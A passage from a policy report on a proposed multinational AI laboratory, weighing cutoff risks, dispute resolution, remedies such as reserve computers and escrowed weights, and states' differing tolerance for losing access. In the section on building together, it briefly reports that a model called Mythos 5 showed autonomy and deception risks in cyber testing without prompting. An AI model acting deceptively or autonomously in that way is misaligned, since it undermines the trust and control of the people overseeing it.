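A customer has time to respond to a fuel cutoff, because a reactor can usually run for a year or more between refuellings and, as Rauf notes, low-enriched uranium can be stored safely for many years. Under the IAEA's agreement with Kazakhstan, the agency must list the goods it plans to export at least 90 days ahead, and a power company with spare fuel can wait that long.

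B would have no such margin, because it cannot stockpile next month's answers before it knows the questions.

Fuel buyers also have more sellers to choose from. The 2005 expert group mentions a Finnish power station that had bought uranium from mines in seven countries within two years, and enrichment from three companies. The leading hosted models come mainly from American companies, so one government could cut B off from several alternatives on the same day.

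### If the host ignores a ruling

A good rule does little for members if a court takes months to apply it. Kazakhstan and the IAEA would take a serious dispute to three arbitrators. After one side names an arbitrator, the other has six months to name its own, and those two have another six months to choose a chair. If they fail, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to choose. The tribunal might take a year to form, whereas the June suspension lasted 19 days. A standing panel with arbitrators on call could hear a case within 48 hours.

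Even a very fast ruling may not prevent an unfair cutoff. In March 1999, within about a day of Germany's request, the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to do all it could to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, while the court considered Germany's case. Arizona executed him the same day the order was issued, and two years later the court confirmed that the order had been binding. A host government that believed its security was at stake might also fail to comply with a ruling by the laboratory's panel, so members will want remedies that do not depend on the host's cooperation.

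| Remedy | How soon it helps | If the host defies the agreement | Effect on the laboratory's power to withdraw access on exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic restoration | When the suspension expires | Fails if the host controls the machines | None, if a final exit has no expiry date |
| Compensation | After months or years | Works only if the host has deposited money abroad | None |
| Reserve capacity in a second state | Within minutes or hours | Works if the second state resists pressure | Small |
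| Escrowed older weights | Within days, if the member has chips ready | Works if the trustee is abroad | Lasting, and greater for newer weights |

Under automatic restoration, every suspension has an expiry date, and the server accepts the member's credentials again on that date unless the panel has signed an extension. This keeps delay and deadlock inside the laboratory from prolonging a suspension. The default matters a great deal if the members themselves vote on the question. Under Forethought's voting shares, with all the equity counted, the United States could keep B disconnected by itself if restoration needed a two-thirds vote. If an extension needed two-thirds instead, the United States could not prolong a suspension without other members' votes, although it could still let an ally's suspension expire by voting against the extension.

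Compensation would discourage a host from careless cutoffs, but it cannot restore a hospital's appointment system. It may also come very late, as it did for Iran. American consumer prices almost tripled between the loan of 1974 and the settlement of 1991, so the $1.6 billion bought much less than the loan had. The host could instead deposit money with a bank in another country when it joined, and the bank could pay members a fixed sum for each day of wrongful interruption. A large country might still consider that a small sum in a crisis.

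Reserve computers in a second state would help members more during a cutoff. The reserve could be smaller than the main site. If essential civilian services made up a tenth of all requests, roughly a tenth of the chips could keep those services running. The second site should have its own list of members and keep serving them until it receives a cutoff order signed by the panel. An order from the first host's government would then have no effect there, but the laboratory could still close B's accounts at both sites after a genuine exit. The main drawback is that a second government could gain access to the weights.

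With escrow, a trustee holds an older version of the model and gives members a copy only if the panel finds that the host has wrongly stopped the service. Nobody can recall that copy afterwards, so its age matters. Suppose the laboratory is 24 months ahead of the best open-weight model and the escrowed weights are 12 months old. As in the earlier calculation, let *c* be the loss from being one month behind for one month. If B has to use the open-weight model during a three-month cutoff, it loses 72*c*. With the escrowed model, B is 13.5 months behind on average and loses 40.5*c*, which is 44% less.

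If B kept that copy and left for good, it would cut its three-year loss of 864*c* by 72*c*, or about 8%. An older copy can therefore help a good deal in a short emergency without removing much of the reason to stay. With weights only six months old, the saving on exit would rise to 162*c*, or 19%.

Escrow is useless, however, if the laboratory is only three months ahead, because anyone could download a better model than the one the trustee holds. It helps most when the laboratory has a long lead, which is also when a released copy could do the most harm if a member misused it or thieves stole it. The founders could begin with a reserve for civilian services and add escrow only if states refused to join without it.

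## When would a state accept access that it can lose?

Even good rules leave some risk of an unfair cutoff, and a state has to decide how much of that risk to accept. The decision depends partly on what the state wants from AI. According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands amplified calls for AI sovereignty after the June order. They may have meant different things by sovereignty.

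IPPR's *Locked in* defines digital sovereignty broadly, as a country's ability to control and shape the technology it relies on. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance on a workshop held five days after the order, suggests "AI agency" as a better term. Its reason is that governments want to be able to act on their own choices, but few expect to do without foreign technology altogether. At least five separate demands fit either definition.

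| What the state wants | What hosted access offers | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted supply | A promise, perhaps with reserve computers abroad | Weights, and chips to run them |
| Secrecy of data | Protection from outsiders, but little from the host | Weights on the state's own computers |
| Control over how the model behaves | Prompts and adapters, within the host's rules | Weights to go beyond the rules, or votes to change them |
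| Domestic industry | A service that local companies can build on | Data centres, contracts and research jobs at home |
| A say in development | Nothing | Votes, and staff inside the laboratory |

A government that does not separate these demands can win the wrong concession. A, the member with its own copy, can alter a finished model freely, but the copy gives it no influence over what the laboratory trains next, how carefully it tests new models or whether it slows down. A vote gives a member some influence over those decisions, but it does not keep a hospital's software running if the member loses hosted access.

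### The fear of chokepoints

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out a well-known theory behind the demand for uninterrupted supply. It describes the world economy as a set of networks of connected nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges. New users tend to connect where many others already have, so a few nodes grow into hubs that are very hard to avoid. Businesses usually build these hubs to save money, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it in two ways. It can collect the information passing through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch everyone. Or it can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

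The state also needs domestic institutions that let it give the necessary orders. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States and its allies could collect information from financial messaging, the system through which banks arrange transfers, and could cut other states off from it, as long as they agreed with one another. On the internet, the United States could collect information but had no institutions for cutting other states off.

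Hosted AI could give a host government both powers, because every request passes through computers on its territory, and those computers can refuse the request. The June order suggests that the US government now thinks it has the legal authority to use the second power.

The theory fits AI imperfectly, however. A bank needs the messaging system that other banks use, whereas B's tax office gains little if other tax offices use the same model. The office can switch models on its own, given enough time. AI is concentrated in a few places mainly because training is expensive and advanced chips are scarce. Farrell and Newman exclude commodity markets with many suppliers from their theory, and routine AI work may come to resemble such a market if open-weight models stay close to the best closed ones.

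Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, accepts that the danger is real but questions how common it is. Many attempts at this kind of coercion fail because the targets anticipate them and take precautions. A state that overuses a hub may also drive away the hub's users. In 2010 China withheld rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, from Japan during a dispute. The pressure seems to have worked, but Drezner says it weakened China's power to coerce in the long term.

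The June suspension may turn out similarly. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, links it to Europe's growing desire for AI sovereignty. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that prominent critics called the decision an own goal, and that Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does.

This is limited comfort to a member, because an attempt at coercion can fail and still close the member's hospitals for a month. Drezner also thinks governments will try this kind of coercion more often than ordinary sanctions, since they need no partners and suffer less harm themselves. That makes it easier to use against allies.

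Part of Drezner's explanation for why vulnerable states joined such networks is that nobody was thinking about coercion at the time. Private companies and non-profits built many of the networks, and American officials took years to realise how they could use them. States have been warier of networks that governments run, such as gas pipelines. They would be wary of a joint laboratory from its first day, especially if its founders said openly that they chose hosting so that they could withdraw access.

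### Buying access

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks middle powers (roughly, the larger economies other than the United States and China) have to import frontier AI. In *Import Imperatives*, written before the June suspension, he argues that they lack the capital, energy, chips and talent to build it. Even their most ambitious projects would only match the computing capacity the United States had a year earlier.

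Leicht distinguishes three risks for importers and suggests a different protection against each:

- A supplier may raise prices or offer a weaker model. The importer should design its systems so that it can change suppliers.
- A supplier may divert scarce computing power to its own training runs or to customers at home. The importer should buy from providers that run their models in several countries.
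- A supplier's government may end access altogether. The importer should run its most sensitive work on secure computers at home, and help keep a developer of somewhat weaker models, such as France's Mistral, in business among its allies.

He does not think a state can remove the last risk entirely, because building its own models on its own computers would be so inefficient in peacetime that the state would run out of money before the emergency came. He also thinks an ordinary API contract is too weak for something so important, because the company sets the terms and often changes them.

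In a July 2026 interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Leicht proposed trading computing power for access. A country might offer an AI company a site where it could have a gigawatt data centre running within one or two years. In return, the company would promise to release its models there on the same terms as in the United States. The company would then have a reason to lobby Washington against restrictions, because it would have a contract to protect.

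Leicht points out that the promise would have held in the June suspension of Fable 5, because Americans lost access too. But Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. Anthropic also complied with the order despite strong commercial reasons to resist it. Lobbying by companies may shorten a cutoff or narrow the next one, but it seems unlikely to stop a government that believes it is facing an emergency.

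Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks a later version of Leicht's strategy, which would combine Europe's industrial strengths with American models. She calls this a recipe for further capture by American AI companies. She and Leicht disagree partly about how much frontier models matter. If they matter less than Leicht believes, Europe would be giving up a strong position for something it could do without.

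### Building together

In August 2026, *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, objected to relying on imports for a different reason. It argued that even perfectly secure access would give a country like Sweden no say in how companies train and oversee their models or how fast they proceed. The paper cites Mythos 5, the model that European cyber defenders badly wanted. After it behaved alarmingly in cyber testing, Britain's AI Security Institute said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

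Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who contributed to the blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, favour its proposed partnership of mid-sized economies. Sweden, for example, could supply low-carbon electricity and researchers, while other members supplied chips or data. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that such a partnership would not automatically put safety first, but its members could at least choose to.

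They argue for votes, which do not require each member to hold the weights. Hosted access would be enough if members had real influence over the laboratory. However, a vote in the partnership would give members no control over the American companies, which would go on training at their own pace. The partnership could reduce the risk from that training only indirectly, for instance by showing that a safer model can compete.

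The partnership also might not be able to reach the frontier. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate that Europe has about a tenth of America's working AI computing capacity. New methods let data centres in different countries train one model together, but nobody has yet demonstrated the most attractive of these at the scale of the largest models.

Leicht roughly estimates that a serious attempt would need 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and $500 billion over four years. The EU is seeking bids for up to seven very large data centres. If all seven were built and each had the 100,000 chips that Abecassis and colleagues expected, they would together have less than a quarter of the chips in Leicht's estimate.

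Leicht thinks a broad group of rich democracies could afford the $500 billion, and that building their own frontier model is the only way to be certain of having one. He still prefers access deals, because the United States could refuse to sell the chips or retaliate in unrelated areas, such as intelligence sharing. He also expects every six months of delay to add at least $100 billion to the cost.

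Members of such a partnership would still have to decide where to run the model. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a short version of the blueprint, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Writing costs the same however many people read the book, so countries save most by sharing that work. Printing costs rise with the number of readers, so each country can run its own copy of the model. This is a good economic argument for weight transfer, since countries can share the cost of training without central hosting. But if members had the weights, the partnership could not withhold the current model from one that left.

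*Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) proposes a looser coalition, starting with Europe, Japan and South Korea, to keep dependence from turning into subordination. Members would share large training runs, computers and testing, but control their own applications and keep buying American technology. Their rights to the shared systems would depend on what they contributed, and major allocations would need a supermajority, so that no member could dominate or hold up the rest. Members could also keep their partnerships with American and Chinese companies. That would make being cut off from the coalition less damaging and the threat of it less effective.

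### Publishing the weights

Some researchers would avoid the problem of recall by publishing the model. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan start from Apertus, an open-source Swiss model that a coalition offers free over the internet, using computers in countries including Switzerland, Norway and Australia. They propose an "Airbus for AI", an international laboratory that would train a family of open base models. Participating companies and national laboratories could shift up to 70% of their spending on initial training to adapting and distributing models.

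Nobody could take such a model away from a state, but a state could also use it without joining the laboratory and keep it after leaving. The laboratory would therefore need other ways to persuade governments to pay, such as offering them influence over which languages and tasks it worked on.

Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East thinks Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work, at a fraction of the price of American ones. But he warns that they replace one kind of dependence with another. Their developers keep the training data and methods secret, so users cannot rule out bias or hidden back doors. He advises choosing systems that let users switch models later.

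Leicht objects to an open model that closely follows the frontier mainly because of security. If the model stayed four months behind, defenders would have four months to prepare before every terrorist group had the same capabilities. The model also would not help a state that mainly feared what the United States could do with a four-month lead.

A state could combine these approaches. The Stanford memo suggests that many countries could meet most of their goals with "good enough" AI and still want assured access to a few frontier capabilities. The United States might offer that access in exchange for safety and security commitments. A government could accept this more easily than running every ministry on a foreign service, because a cutoff would stop less of its work. The memo adds that many governments do not trust American assurances, so they would want some leverage.

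### How much risk is worth taking?

A simple condition, original to this report and purely illustrative, shows how the benefits of access trade off against the risk of losing it.

Suppose membership brings a state a benefit *b* each year, after its contributions, compared with its outside option. Each year there is a probability *q* of an unjustified cutoff. If that happens, the state forfeits *b* for the year and the disruption costs it a further *S*. Joining pays on average if

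$$(1-q)b - qS > 0, \quad \text{which means} \quad q < \frac{b}{b+S}$$

Let *b* be 10. If only a few research institutes use the model, *S* might be 40, and the state can tolerate a yearly risk of up to 20%. If hospitals and tax offices depend on it, *S* might be 190, and the limit falls to 5%. In the earlier kill-switch example, where any one of nine founders could stop the service, the yearly risk was 8.6%. The state would accept that risk in the first case but not in the second.

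Deeper dependence usually brings larger benefits too. If *b* doubled to 20 as *S* rose from 40 to 190, the tolerable risk would fall to 9.5% instead of 5%. It falls whenever the loss from disruption grows faster than the benefit.

The more a member depends on the laboratory, the more it loses by leaving. The laboratory wants this, but it also makes members less willing to accept any risk of an unfair cutoff. Reserve computers in a second state ease this conflict because they reduce the harm from wrongful cutoffs only. If a member keeps its own open-weight model ready, that also reduces the harm from a wrongful cutoff, but the member then loses less by leaving, which weakens the deterrent.

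Dependence also grows after a state joins. At a yearly risk of 10%, the state in the example gains 5 a year on average while *S* is 40, but loses 10 a year once *S* reaches 190. By then, leaving may be so expensive that the state stays in an arrangement it would never have entered. A government that foresees this could limit what it runs on the service, or negotiate guarantees that strengthen as its use grows.

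The condition is crude in several ways. It treats a small, steady loss and a rare disaster as equally bad if the average loss is the same, but most governments would give up something to avoid the disaster. It also assumes that a cutoff wipes out a full year's benefit, when a 19-day suspension would remove only about a twentieth of it. Above all, nobody can estimate *q* with much confidence, because there have been few comparable cutoffs.

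### Different states, different answers

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) argues that a state's best strategy depends on how fast AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States will have the means and the motive to restrict its best models. So *b* and *q* may rise together, and states may want access most when they have the least reason to trust it.

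**A leading power.** If American companies already have a model as good as the laboratory's, *b* is small for the United States and the threat of a cutoff gives it little reason to stay. If it also hosts the computers, it hardly needs to fear a cutoff. It would join mainly for other reasons, such as getting its allies' money or seeing more of what they were building. It would probably be glad to accept hosting on its own territory, but much less willing to accept it on someone else's.

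The United States might also try to discourage its allies from founding a laboratory without it. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August 2026 on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Under the draft, countries could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter, but the wording could cover a joint laboratory.

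A state that supplies the chip industry could retaliate against a host that cut off its access. The Netherlands has ASML, whose machines print the patterns on advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. If the threat of retaliation reduced the yearly risk of being cut off from 8% to 4%, a state willing to accept a risk of up to 5% would find membership worthwhile. Winter-Levy considers this kind of leverage valuable in almost every future. Farrell and Newman have since argued in Foreign Affairs that other states, starting with China, are now using their own chokepoints against the United States.

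But such threats work slowly. Stopping exports of chip-making machines would not restore a hospital's software the next day. The Stanford memo warns that a state may be able to use its leverage only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers. Leicht would have a coalition use its leverage to bargain hard for chips, while Brookings would keep it in the background, since open threats could provoke the confrontation the coalition wants to avoid. Suppliers are also vulnerable. For example, Noetra, a Japanese project to develop AI for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

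A mid-sized economy without a vital product to withhold depends more on the laboratory's rules. But its alternative to joining may be an American service that it could also lose. Suppose it would lose 190 if that service were cut off, as it would with the laboratory's, and it thinks there is a 5% chance of this each year. Staying outside the laboratory then carries an expected loss of 9.5 a year, so the risk it can accept from the laboratory rises from 5% to 9.75%. This reasoning fails if the laboratory's computers are also in the United States, because one order could then stop both services.

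Such a country could also run hospitals and tax offices on open-weight models and use the laboratory only for scientific research and cyber defence. If this reduced *b* from 10 to 6 and *S* from 190 to 40, the limit would rise to 13%. The country would accept less benefit in return for a tolerable risk, and the laboratory would have less leverage over it.

**A poor state without the chips to run the model** would gain little from a copy of the weights unless someone else ran it. In practice, it would choose between the laboratory's service and an open-weight model, such as Apertus, run on another provider's computers. Few of its public services may depend on AI at first, in which case *S* is low and the state can accept a fairly high risk of cutoff. That would change if its clinics and schools came to depend on the service.

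A state that contributes little is the easiest member to cut off, since it can do little in return. The Stanford memo cannot identify any leverage for such a state, and under Brookings' rule its small contribution would bring it only limited rights. Philanthropic organisations have begun to arrange access to American models for particular uses in poorer countries. According to the memo, these deals are unlikely to grow into a reliable system. A joint laboratory could offer more by guaranteeing every member a minimum quota and the same right of appeal, whatever it paid.
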